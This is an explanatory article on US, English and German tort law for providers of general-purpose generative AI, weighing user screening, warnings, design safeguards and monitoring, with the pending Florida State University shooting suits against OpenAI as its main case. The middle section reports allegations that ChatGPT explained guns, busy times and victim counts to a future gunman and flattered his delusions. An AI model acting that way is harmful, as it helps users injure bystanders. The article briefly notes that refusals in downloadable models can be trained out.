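# What providers of general-purpose generative AI owe: checking users, warning them, or building safeguards

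## What is a general-purpose generative tool, and what can its provider do to prevent harm?

A general-purpose generative tool is an AI system that produces text, images, sound or code for a wide range of lawful uses, and leaves the choice of use to the user. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT are the most familiar kind, but image generators, voice generators and coding assistants also qualify. People use these tools to write wedding speeches, mock up kitchens and debug software, but some use them to plan frauds, write malicious code or make sexual pictures of a classmate. US courts have only begun to decide what the company behind such a tool owes to its users and to the people those users may harm, and they are mostly applying existing negligence and product liability law.

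These tools are general because of how developers build them. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts foundation models, which underlie most current tools, with narrow models. Developers train a narrow model on data from one domain, so a model that steers a car cannot also diagnose a disease. They train a foundation model first on a vast body of data (for text models, much of the text on the internet) and then add skills through further training. The company does not pick a single use and could not list every use that customers will find.

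The provider is the company that supplies the tool to the public or to other businesses. A deployer is a business that builds the provider's model into its own product, as a greeting-card firm might do with an image model. The user is whoever types the request. A third-party victim is someone who is harmed by what the user does with the result, and may never have used the tool or agreed to its terms. One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, runs ChatGPT for the public and also sells other firms access to its models through an API, a software connection for sending requests.

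An app whose only function is to remove the clothes from real people in photographs has hardly any lawful customers, so vetting them would be pointless, and the obvious precaution is not to sell it. The supplier of a diagnostic system for hospitals may have a few dozen customers, know them all by name and train their staff, so asking one more question about who they are takes almost no effort. By contrast, the provider of a general-purpose tool may have millions of customers it has never met, and a dishonest request can read exactly like an honest one.

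In a May 2026 podcast interview, Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*, New York University law professor Mark Geistfeld gave the example of an Anthropic model that was very good at finding flaws in software. An attacker could use it to bring down a power grid, and the grid's own engineers could use it to find the flaws first. Anthropic gave the model to cybersecurity specialists before any wider release, so for a while it treated a general-purpose model like a professional tool.

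### Four precautions and when each one acts

A provider screens users by checking, before giving them access, who they are, how old they are or what they want the tool for. It can require this for the whole tool or only part of it. Ramakrishnan mentions providers that reserve certain capabilities for users who have proved their age or professional identity.

A warning appears when someone uses the tool. It describes a risk and how to avoid it, but depends on the user to follow it.

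Design safeguards are features of the tool that reduce harm whoever the user is. Some are built into the model through training. After its first round of training, a text model can only continue a passage in a likely way. According to Ramakrishnan, developers next train it on example requests paired with good answers, prepared by human annotators or other models. This training can also suppress certain answers, such as advice on making weapons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers then build a second model that scores answers roughly as people would, and adjust the first model until its answers score higher. Other safeguards are added outside the model. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company adds to each conversation. A filter checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

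Once users have access, the provider can monitor how they use the tool. It can use automated flags or human reviewers to look for suspicious requests, odd patterns of use and attempts to get round the safeguards, and can then restrict or close an account.

Most of these measures assume that the provider keeps the model on its own servers, which is the usual arrangement for the most advanced models. The provider can then cut off a user or a deployer at any time. A company that publishes its model for anyone to download can't do this, and it can't screen the people who copy the model or monitor how they use it. It can still train refusals into the model and attach a warning, but a determined user can often train the refusals out.

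### One image generator, three people at risk

Suppose a company offers an image generator on the web to anyone with an email address. A man asks it for an illustrated chart of edible mushrooms, prints it and goes foraging. A fourteen-year-old girl with an eating disorder uploads photographs of herself, night after night, and asks for thinner versions. A third user, an adult with a genuine passport, uploads a holiday picture of his former partner and asks for a nude version, which he means to send to her employer. Each entry below assumes that the precaution works as intended.

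| Precaution | The careless forager | The vulnerable girl | The woman in the holiday picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: an age and identity check at sign-up | No help: he is an adult with an honest purpose | Keeps her out, or puts her in a restricted version | The former partner passes; having given his name may deter him |
| Warning: a notice beside the image | Tells him not to identify food from generated pictures | Weak against a compulsion; a helpline number may reach her | No help: she never sees it, and he intends the harm |
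| Design safeguard: limits in the model, filters around it | The tool declines to draw identification charts | The tool declines to slim down photographs of real people | The tool does not produce nudes of real people |
| Monitoring: flags and human review | Little help: a single ordinary request | A pattern over several weeks can trigger a flag | May stop him at the second attempt, or protect the next woman |

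A warning can protect others only if the user heeds it, so it fails when the user is the danger. Screening sorts people by facts that the provider can verify, such as age, but the provider can't verify the former partner's intention. Only the design safeguard offers some protection to all three people, and it does so without anyone having to find out who they are. But it also restricts users who pose no danger, such as a mycologist who wants a teaching chart or a tailor who wants to see a customer's suit in a smaller size.

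### What a claimant has to prove

Suppose that the company took none of these precautions and all three people came to harm. Their claims would fall under tort law, the law on compensation for wrongful injury, which in the United States is mostly state law and historically the work of judges. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a claimant in negligence must ordinarily establish four elements:

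- **Duty.** The defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care for the safety of a given class of people.
- **Breach.** The defendant failed to take that care.
- **Harm.** The claimant suffered an injury of a kind that the courts recognise.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two was direct enough. Typically that means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated such an injury.

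English law also starts from ordinary negligence. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on English law and new technology, applied it to AI in July 2026. However, the example that *What To Know As Legal Duty To Consider AI Takes Shape* (Frank and Costa, 2026) reports is about a professional who fails to use AI, not a company that supplies it.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that a company owes a duty of care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. How far this duty covers strangers whom a user harms on purpose is disputed. In their example of misuse, a company releases a powerful general-purpose system without carefully testing how people might abuse it and without reasonably effective safeguards. Within months, someone uses the system to write a computer worm that does millions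 of dollars of damage. The company breached its duty by releasing the system carelessly. Causation is established because, in the example, the attacker could not have made the worm without the system, or with a properly safeguarded version of it. The harm is damage to property, which courts readily recognise.

Causation affects the choice between precautions because the claimant has to connect the injury to the particular precaution that the company left out. If the woman in the holiday picture complains that the company checked nobody's identity, she will struggle to show that a check would have stopped the man, because he would have passed it. She has a much easier argument if she complains about the missing output filter. Some victims will not be able to make either argument. As van der Merwe and colleagues point out, a person whose bank login is stolen with the help of AI may never learn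 that AI was involved.

She also has difficulty with the element of harm. The forager suffered a bodily injury, the standard case in negligence, whereas she suffered distress and perhaps lost a job. Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid emotional or purely economic injury only in narrow circumstances, and he wants courts to widen that duty for AI. Until they do, she may have to rely on other torts or on statutes.

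Product liability holds makers and sellers responsible for harm caused by a defective product. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness as such. According to the Congressional Research Service, it is generally enough to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. Lawyers sort defects into three types. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. An analogy would be a server running a corrupted copy of the company's output filter. A design defect is a fault in the design itself, which a claimant usually shows by pointing to a safer and practicable alternative, such as a filter the company could have built but did not. A warning defect is a lack of adequate instructions or warnings about a foreseeable risk.

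Product liability is only partly strict, though people often describe it as strict, meaning that taking care is no defence. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that an influential 1998 restatement of the law adopted a test for design defects that weighs risk against utility, which is closer to negligence.

More fundamentally, negligence and product liability differ in what the court examines. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that negligence focuses on the provider's conduct, and product liability on how the thing itself performs. He explained that a manufacturer's safety decisions become part of a physical product, so a court can judge a ladder without asking how the ladder company behaved. The four precautions divide roughly the same way. Filters, trained refusals and printed warnings are parts of the thing, while vetting customers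 and watching accounts look more like conduct. An age check coded into the sign-up page could count as either, which is one reason for claimants to plead both theories. Whether courts will treat AI models as products is still open.

### The American Law Institute and the layers of a system

The 1998 restatement came from the American Law Institute, a private organisation of judges, practising lawyers and scholars. Its Restatements summarise US case law as rules with commentary, mainly for courts to use. The Institute has no formal legal authority, according to the Copyright Alliance's *ALI Copyright Restatement Project*, and its Restatements do not bind courts, but judges cite them so often that they shape decisions. Drafters start from the rule most courts follow, but they also consider recent trends, the fit with the rest of the law and which of the competing rules is more desirable, according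 to the Institute's *Clarifying the Nature of the ALI's Work* (2017).

The American Law Institute's Council approved a project on AI in October 2024, according to the Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project's reporters, the scholars who write the drafts, are Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan. Their advisers include judges, academics, lawyers who represent injured people, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. The project will produce Principles rather than a Restatement because there are too few cases to restate. Principles mainly address legislatures, agencies and private actors, but they can address courts where an area is very new (American Law Institute, 2025). The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, and leaves defamation and privacy to other projects (The ALI Adviser, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*). It would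 therefore cover the forager's claim but not the claim over the nude picture as described.

Geistfeld's account of layers is the project's most useful idea so far for working out a provider's duties. An AI product is built in layers, with a base model at the bottom and other companies' additional training, guardrails and software on top, whereas an ordinary product passes from the maker of a part to the assembler to the shop. Geistfeld argued in the Consumer Finance Monitor interview that each company's obligations should follow from what it can control at its own layer. Only the developer of the base model chooses the data for its basic training, and companies higher up cannot redo that choice, so the developer remains responsible for it. A firm that trains the model further for law offices or banks is responsible for the data it adds. When one company builds the model and others offer it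 to the public, the companies offering it are the ones able to monitor its use.

When a greeting-card firm offers an image model on its website, the firm and the model's developer can prevent harm in different ways. The developer can leave nude photographs out of the training data. The firm receives customers' complaints and has access to their accounts, so it can see when a customer has uploaded the same woman's face forty times.

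However, the division is not strict. Ramakrishnan stresses that a developer who offers its model through an API keeps control over the whole process, so it too can look for suspicious requests, and it can cut off the card firm altogether. How much a developer at the bottom of the stack can see and stop depends on how it chose to release the model, and Geistfeld's test of actual control has to take that choice into account.

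So far this is the reporters' thinking and not the position of the Institute, which adopts a text only after its Council and members both approve it. Geistfeld said in May 2026 that the first set of materials was nearly ready for the advisers, that an earlier attempt to separate products from services had met a lukewarm reception, and that the whole project would take "easily a decade". He also expected courts to cite preliminary drafts well before the project ends, although the American Law Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that nobody should cite Preliminary or Council Drafts, which are not public. The summer issue of the American Law Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists the project as ongoing and records no vote on it at the May 2026 annual meeting. The latest step listed in the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*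 was an advisers' meeting on October 30, 2026, to discuss another Preliminary Draft. The members next meet in May 2027, so the Institute cannot adopt any part of the text before then.

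## Does a provider owe care to people its users might harm?

The forager and the girl in the earlier example are the company's own customers, so it is fairly easy to argue that it owes them some care. The woman in the holiday picture never dealt with the company, and her former partner harmed her on purpose. A US court could treat the release of the image generator as conduct that put her at risk, in which case the company owed her ordinary care. Or it could treat her former partner as the danger and the company as an outsider that failed to restrain him, in which case the company probably owed her nothing.

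Judges decide whether a duty exists, often before either side has produced any evidence, whereas juries normally decide whether a defendant was careless. If a judge finds that a provider owed no duty, the provider may never have to hand over its safety tests or explain why it left out a filter.

### Creating a risk or failing to control someone else

The American Law Institute's Restatement of liability for physical and emotional harm, a separate work from the 1998 restatement on products, covers both descriptions. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. A court can remove or narrow the duty only in exceptional cases, for a stated reason of principle or policy that covers a whole class of cases. Under section 19, conduct can be negligent because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's wrongdoing. For example,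 a driver who leaves the keys in an unlocked car outside a bar may be negligent towards a pedestrian whom a thief runs over with it.

Under Section 37, people who did not create a risk have no duty to protect others from it unless an exception applies. The most relevant exception here, in Section 41, covers those who have a special relationship with the dangerous person. It lists parents of dependent children, custodians of prisoners, employers of staff whose jobs put them in a position to do harm, and mental-health professionals with patients, a category that goes back to California's *Tarasoff* decision. The list does not include software companies and their subscribers. Courts can add relationships to it, but they rarely add ordinary commercial ones.

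A chatbot provider's system can write a blackmailer's letter, whereas a telephone company only carries his words and a stationer only sells him the paper. If a user asks for a message that sounds like a bank's fraud department, and the model writes one convincing enough for the user to empty a pensioner's account, it is odd to describe the provider's part as failing to control the user.

The commentary to section 37 supports treating this as creating a risk, because it directs courts to consider a defendant's whole conduct rather than isolate the step the defendant failed to take. A driver who doesn't brake has technically omitted something, but the driving created the danger. The same goes for a manufacturer that sells a product without a warning. On that approach, a missing output filter is part of a careless release.

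However, almost any business creates some risk in this sense, including a company that rents a van to a kidnapper. If every contribution to a crime counted, section 37 would cover very little. So the argument for a duty needs something more, most plausibly that the tool makes the harm noticeably easier to cause or worse. A model easily meets that test if it writes working malicious code for someone who cannot program, but barely meets it if it repeats a building's opening hours. Strictly, section 7 leaves such differences to the later questions of carelessness and causation, but judges who find a claim far-fetched often dismiss it for lack of duty instead.

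Describing the provider as an outsider makes more sense when the victim complains that nobody called the police or closed the account, because the danger then comes from the user and the company's fault is inaction. Even then, the provider isn't quite a stranger to the user, since it has a contract with him, may hold a record of everything he typed, and can end his access. But traditional law doesn't usually impose a duty to stop someone just because a company has the practical power to do so.

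Whether a provider owes a duty will therefore most likely depend on which precaution the victim says was missing. Claims about trained refusals and filters concern what the provider built, so they resemble claims that it created a risk. Claims that it should have reported users resemble claims that it failed to control others. Claims about screening are harder to classify, because the provider supplies the tool but the complaint is about who received it.

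The law professor Jane Bambauer starts instead from the relationship between the chatbot and its user. According to *Negligent AI Speech*, a 2023 summary of her essay by the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, she expects courts to find little duty if they see the two as strangers, since people generally can't sue over bad information in a book. A specialised medical or legal system might owe its user the care that a professional owes a client. As a starting point, she suggests treating AI output like search results or mass media. That helps with the forager, who relied on the tool's output, but not with the woman in the picture, who objects that the tool made something for someone else to use against her.

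State courts also differ. In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver using FaceTime, Apple's video-calling app, crashed into a family's car and killed a five-year-old girl. Her parents argued that Apple could have locked the app for drivers and had already described a way to do so in a patent. A California appeal court found no duty, partly because the connection between Apple's design and the crash was too weak and partly because a duty would burden phone makers and users. In *Maynard v. Snapchat*, a case about an app that displayed a driver's speed, Georgia's highest court was more willing to find a duty to design against foreseeable misuse.

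The leading AI case is pending in Florida. The state's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a duty arises when a defendant's conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, which is close to the rule in section 7. But Florida's appeal courts have said that a defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent a third person's crime unless it controls the criminal, the premises or the instrument of harm. A chatbot company will cite those decisions against a claimant who relies on *McCain*.

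### When the user's crime breaks the causal link

A provider that owes a duty can still argue that the user's crime, not its own carelessness, legally caused the injury. This argument concerns proximate cause, a link direct enough to justify liability. Older decisions often treated a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, an event so independent that it relieved anyone who acted earlier of responsibility.

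Modern courts more often ask whether the crime was one of the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who ignores a broken lock on the street door can't escape liability just because the tenant's attacker was a criminal, since the lock was there to keep criminals out. Section 34 of the Restatement applies the same idea to independent acts in general. If a reasonable company would have added a filter to stop people from making computer worms, and someone makes a worm because there was no filter, his crime is one of the risks that made leaving out the filter careless.

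That reasoning removes one defence, but it doesn't prove that the filter would have prevented the harm. Suppose the attacker already had a working worm and asked the model only to tidy the comments in his code. The crime was foreseeable, and the company may well have been careless, but the worm would have spread anyway. Liability is also limited in scope. If a company carelessly leaves out a filter for malicious code, and a user uses an innocent recipe to poison someone, the injury falls outside the risk that the filter addressed.

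A provider can know that some of its users will attempt fraud without knowing which ones. That general knowledge may be enough to require a safer design for everybody, but a duty to act against a particular user will normally require some sign from that user. These two levels of foreseeability are easy to confuse in litigation, and defendants have an interest in focusing the argument on the individual user.

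### Why New York refused a duty to police a market

*Hamilton v. Beretta*, decided by New York's highest court in 2001, is probably the best precedent for a provider that doesn't want to vet its customers. Relatives of people killed with handguns had sued 49 manufacturers in federal court. They argued that the companies sold so carelessly that they supplied an illegal market, and that closer supervision of distributors and dealers would have kept guns from criminals. They did not claim that the guns were defective. A jury found 15 of the manufacturers negligent, but only one surviving victim's claim ended in damages. The federal appeal court then asked the New York court whether state law imposed a duty on manufacturers to take care in how they sold guns.

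The court held that the gun manufacturers owed the claimants no duty of care. It explained that a defendant generally has no duty to control third persons, even where it could do so in practice. The exceptions involve a relationship that puts the defendant in the best position to protect against the risk. Here the possible claimants included almost anyone shot with an illegal handgun, and each gun had passed from the manufacturer through a wholesaler, a dealer and often several later owners or a thief before it reached the killer. The police had recovered only one of the guns, so most of the claimants couldn't identify the maker, let alone the sale that should not have happened. The court wanted more tangible evidence that the manufacturers were a direct link in the chain of events leading to the shootings and could realistically have prevented them.

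Much of this carries over to a general duty to screen AI users. A provider with hundreds of millions of accounts could face claims from anyone its users defrauded. Most of those offenders would have passed a passport check at sign-up. A judge would also have no obvious way to limit the duty to AI, because the same argument would apply to search engines and word processors.

But chatbot providers differ greatly from the gun manufacturers in *Hamilton*. A chatbot provider often deals with the user directly, without a dealer, and its records may show exactly what the tool produced. It can change a hosted model after release, while a gun manufacturer cannot change a pistol it has already sold. The victim can also complain about the tool itself, whereas the guns in *Hamilton* worked as intended. The New York judges expressly left open whether a duty might arise in a different case. *Hamilton*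 is therefore strong authority against a duty to supervise a whole market of buyers, but much weaker authority against a duty to put a reasonable filter on one's own product.

### The Florida State University suit

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that the accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, had pleaded not guilty. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed in the shooting, sued OpenAI in federal court on May 10, 2026. Her complaint, *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), is the most direct test so far of whether a provider owes care to strangers a user sets out to kill.

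Joshi alleges that Ikner had hundreds of conversations with ChatGPT over several months. He told it that he was lonely and depressed and had been bullied. ChatGPT suggested a therapist, but answered most of his questions about suicide with statistics and gave a hotline message only twice. He also discussed extremist politics and earlier school shootings. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked. It answered his questions about when the student union was busiest and how many victims it takes for a shooting to make national news. On the day of the shooting, he asked what would happen if there were a shooting at the university, and then what would happen to the shooter. Joshi also alleges that nobody at OpenAI reviewed any of these conversations. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors gave a similar account of the advice.

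OpenAI denies responsibility. Its spokesperson said ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal. The company told the Miami Herald that after the shooting it found an account apparently linked to the suspect and passed the details to police.

Joshi's pleading uses both descriptions of a provider's role. She asserts a duty to design ChatGPT so that it does not encourage users to harm bystanders, which is a claim about creating a risk. She also faults OpenAI for not alerting a person who could have called the police. *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT* (Agraz, 2026) lists failure to warn and negligent entrustment among her other claims.

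| What Joshi complains of | How it looks as a question of duty | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT answered questions about guns, crowds and publicity | OpenAI's own system added to the risk | The facts were easy to find elsewhere |
| ChatGPT flattered the user and fed his delusions | OpenAI's own system added to the risk | She has to show that the replies influenced him |
| No system connected the warning signs or sent them for review | Arguable either way: a missing design feature, or a failure to watch a user | Each question had innocent explanations |
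| Nobody alerted the police | A failure to control or report someone else | She probably needs a special relationship |
| OpenAI did not warn the public | The ordinary duty of a seller, if ChatGPT is a product | A general notice would hardly have protected her husband |

Joshi also argues that OpenAI took on a duty to everyone, because the mission of the nonprofit that heads the group is to benefit all of humanity. This looks like her weakest argument, because a mission statement is far from the kind of undertaking that usually creates a duty. The law sometimes holds people to a protective task they have voluntarily begun, such as guarding a crossing, but usually only if they increased the danger or someone relied on them.

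OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case in September 2026. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plan and that the law did not require it to give a warning that might have stopped him. That is a serious answer to the complaint that nobody called the police, but a less complete answer to the complaint about design, which depends on whether OpenAI should have expected some user to plan a shooting. A company can expect that without knowing which user it will be.

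Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) defends the company on the individual warning signs, arguing that most people who think about suicide never attack anyone and that a student afraid of a campus shooting might ask what would follow one. This is persuasive for each message alone. Joshi replies that the messages should be read together, and points out that ChatGPT had enough memory to recall that the user had recently become a Christian. But a pattern is far easier to see once the ending is known, and the relevant messages in her complaint were selected from hundreds, many of them about homework, exercise and dating.

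Causation may be harder for her to establish than duty. By her own account, the shotgun that ChatGPT had explained failed to fire, and the gunman went back to his car for a handgun, so the advice on the shotgun probably did not contribute to Chabba's death. ChatGPT had also discussed the handgun, and the attack began shortly before noon, within the busy period it had described. But a student at the university could easily have learned without a chatbot that the union is busy at lunchtime. The allegation that months of flattering conversation emboldened him avoids this problem, because encouragement is not something he could have looked up in a public source, but it would be hard to prove how the conversations affected his thinking.

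By October the case had grown to include a suit that Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, filed in August (Cross 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI then urged the court to dismiss three suits together. It argued mainly that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, much less a defective one (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Joshi, meanwhile, had answered that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). The motions appear to be still pending in early December 2026. If the court denies them, it will have decided only that the alleged facts, if true, could amount to a claim.

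### Why knowing that some users will offend does not make an accomplice

The state of Florida's suit goes further than Joshi's by accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters, including the one in Tallahassee (WNYC, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). Rinkerman (2026) describes it as the first suit of its kind by a state. To accept the claim, a court would have to treat the company as a participant in the crime. US courts have been narrowing that kind of liability for suppliers of general-purpose products since the litigation over video recorders.

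In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax recorder because some buyers copied films illegally. The Supreme Court borrowed a rule from patent law that a seller is not liable for its customers' infringement merely because it sells a device that can also be put to substantial lawful uses. The Betamax met that test because people used it to record programmes to watch later. *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer v. Grokster* (2005) concerned file-sharing software that could also be used lawfully. This time the supplier lost because it had actively encouraged copying, for example by marketing the program to former users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service known for pirated music.

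In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to violence. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal law against aiding terrorism. The companies knew that the group used their platforms, and their algorithms recommended its videos to people likely to watch them. The Court unanimously held that this did not make the companies liable, because aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and they had treated Islamic State much as they treated everyone else.

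Two years later, the gun industry won on the same principle in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025). Mexico claimed that US manufacturers knowingly supplied dealers who sold to traffickers. A 2005 statute protects gun companies from most suits over criminal misuse, so to qualify for an exception Mexico had to show that the companies had aided illegal sales. The Court, again unanimous, found that Mexico had not identified particular criminal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. It considered the manufacturers indifferent, but did not think they aided illegal sales by knowing that some dealers break the law and failing to supervise them better.

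*Cox v. Sony*, decided on March 25, 2026, is the strictest of these decisions. Music companies had repeatedly told Cox, an internet service provider, that particular subscribers were downloading songs illegally. Cox kept many of them connected, and a jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court threw out the verdict. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that a supplier is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended the infringement. A claimant can prove intent only by showing that the supplier induced the infringement, as Grokster did, or offered a service tailored to infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, even though it knew which accounts were involved.

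Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to two routes. In her view, the earlier cases had left room for other common-law theories, including aiding and abetting.

On this approach, the supplier of an app that only undresses people in photographs risks liability because its service is tailored to a wrong, while the supplier of a general image generator does not unless it advertises the tool as a way to humiliate a former girlfriend. *Cox* is a copyright case and does not directly govern claims over a nude picture or a shooting, but together with *Taamneh* it shows how unwilling the Supreme Court is to infer a shared purpose from knowledge.

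Florida can answer that ChatGPT did more than carry other people's material, because it composed replies for this user about this campus. That makes the assistance more substantial than anything in *Taamneh*, but it doesn't establish a guilty state of mind. The state's attorney general has said that ChatGPT would face a murder charge if it were a person. Because it isn't a person, the law of accomplices is a poor fit unless the state can show that people at OpenAI knew about the conversations and chose to help.

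None of this settles a negligence claim, which doesn't require intent. An accomplice is liable for somebody else's wrong, so courts ask whether he intended to further it, whereas a negligent defendant is liable for its own carelessness. The driver who left the keys in the car didn't want the thief to hit a pedestrian, but that is no defence. The sources of law also differ. In *Cox* the justices were reluctant to extend liability under a federal statute when Congress had not done so expressly, but state judges made the law of negligence and can extend it.

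Repeated notices about named subscribers did not make Cox a contributor to their infringement. But in a negligence case, repeated warnings about a named user would be among the best evidence a victim could have, if the court accepted that the provider owed the victim a duty.

Providers will still try to apply these decisions to generative AI. In *Taamneh* the Court remarked that the claimants had identified no duty requiring communication services to cut off customers who use them for illegal ends. The University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications summarises the case too broadly, as a finding that Twitter and Google had no duty when people simply used their platforms as intended. The Court was interpreting a terrorism statute, not deciding what state negligence law requires of a company whose own system writes the answer. The remark will help providers more against claims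 that they should have removed a user than against claims about what their model produced.

### Section 230 and free speech

Two defences could end a case before a court reaches any of these questions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This is why victims of defamatory posts usually can't sue the website. However, anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information counts as a provider of it and gets no protection for it.

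Joshi argues that OpenAI falls outside the immunity because ChatGPT analyses and composes text instead of passively storing what others post. This seems the better reading of the statute for text that the model writes. The company's position is stronger where a tool only displays a passage from a website or repeats the user's own words, and one conversation can contain both kinds of output. Appeal courts have not yet settled which output the immunity covers.

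The First Amendment defence is less predictable. The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking with characters on a chatbot app. The defendants argued mainly that free speech barred all her claims and that the app was not a product. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reported that Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the tort claims on free-speech grounds. That title slightly overstates the ruling, because the judge said only that she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her decision. The case also concerned harm to a user, so it does not directly help Joshi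 prove a duty to strangers.

Even if output is speech, some claims can still proceed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeal court allowed relatives of three murder victims to sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed closely. For the purposes of its motion, the publisher had conceded that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and most of the answers in Joshi's complaint are facts that a newspaper or an encyclopedia could print. A claim about missing safeguards is safer than a claim that certain facts were too dangerous to state, but a court may suspect that the two claims are really the same.

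### Omissions in England, knowledge in Germany

English judges draw the line between acts and omissions more openly, by asking whether the defendant made matters worse or merely failed to improve them. In *Robinson v Chief Constable of West Yorkshire* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that police officers owed a duty to an elderly passer-by whom they knocked over while arresting a suspect, because their own actions had injured her. In *Tindall v Chief Constable of Thames Valley* (2024), officers put up a warning sign on an icy road and later removed it, and a driver then died in a crash. The claim failed because the police had not made the road more dangerous than they found it.

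A company whose model writes a fraudster's letter arguably makes matters worse, whereas one that doesn't report him only fails to make them better. In England, a company would be liable for that failure only if an exception applied. Lord Goff set out the main exceptions in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), where vandals had set fire to an empty cinema and damaged the neighbouring buildings. The owners were not liable because they had no reason to expect a fire. But Lord Goff thought that a person might be liable for creating a source of danger that others could foreseeably set off. He gave the example of someone who stores the fireworks for a village display in an unlocked shed, where boys find them. A claimant against an AI company would argue that an unfiltered model is a similar source of danger, and the company would argue that it is more like a library.

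England's counterpart to the Betamax case, *CBS Songs v Amstrad* (1988), also included a negligence claim. Record companies sued the maker of a twin-deck cassette recorder that copied tapes at high speed. The House of Lords held that Amstrad had not authorised illegal copying and owed the record companies no duty of care to prevent it. Providers can cite this as a general refusal to impose such a duty, but the loss was purely economic, and English courts are much readier to find a duty where someone suffers bodily injury.

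German law gives more weight to what a company learns after release. Its starting point is close to section 7. Anyone who creates or maintains a source of danger must take necessary and reasonable precautions to protect others, and may have to pay damages if they don't. Courts can also order someone who contributed to an infringement of another person's rights to stop, without proof of fault, if they neglected a reasonable duty to check. For online services, the duty to check typically begins when they receive notice of a clear violation.

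In 2013 the German Federal Court of Justice applied this approach to machine-generated text. When people typed a businessman's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the words for "Scientology" and "fraud". The court regarded the suggestions as Google's own content because its software had produced them, so Google could not rely on the protection for other people's material. The court did not require Google to check every suggestion beforehand, but held that it became responsible once it knew that a particular suggestion violated someone's rights.

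That is nearly the reverse of *Cox*, where notice of particular infringers made no difference. If a German court treated an image generator the same way, the woman in the holiday picture would have to find out about the first generated image herself, but once she wrote to the company, it would have to take reasonable steps to stop the tool from making more such images of her.

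## When does the law make other sellers check their customers?

A hardware shop can sell an axe to a stranger without asking his name or why he wants it. Judges have made exceptions, mostly for sellers who ignored an alarming fact about a buyer or who sold something with an obvious criminal use. Legislatures and regulators have gone further by requiring banks, gun dealers and pharmacists to make checks before serving anyone. A claimant who wants AI companies to screen their users will argue from these examples.

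### Negligent entrustment

Joshi's claims over the Florida State University shooting include negligent entrustment, which makes someone liable for supplying a thing to a person likely to use it dangerously. Many states take their definition from section 390 of the American Law Institute's Second Restatement of Torts (1965).

Under section 390, the defendant must have supplied a chattel, meaning a movable thing such as a car or a gun, whether by selling, lending or giving it away. The supplier must have known, or had reason to know, that the recipient was likely to use it in a way that created an unreasonable risk of physical harm. That likelihood must come from something about the recipient. The section lists youth and inexperience, then adds "or otherwise", which courts have stretched to cover drunkenness and mental illness. The use must physically harm the recipient or someone the supplier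 should have expected it to endanger.

A chatbot that runs on a company's own servers may not be a chattel, since the user never takes possession of anything. Even if a court treated it as one, the woman in the holiday picture could not rely on section 390, because she suffered no physical harm.

"Reason to know" is also narrower than "should know". Under the same Restatement, a person has reason to know a fact if information he already has would lead a sensible person to infer it. "Should know" can include what he would have found out by making enquiries that he had a duty to make. On its wording, section 390 therefore makes a seller liable for ignoring a warning sign but doesn't require him to look for one. However, judges often treat the two phrases as the same, which gives claimants some room to argue that sellers have a duty to ask.

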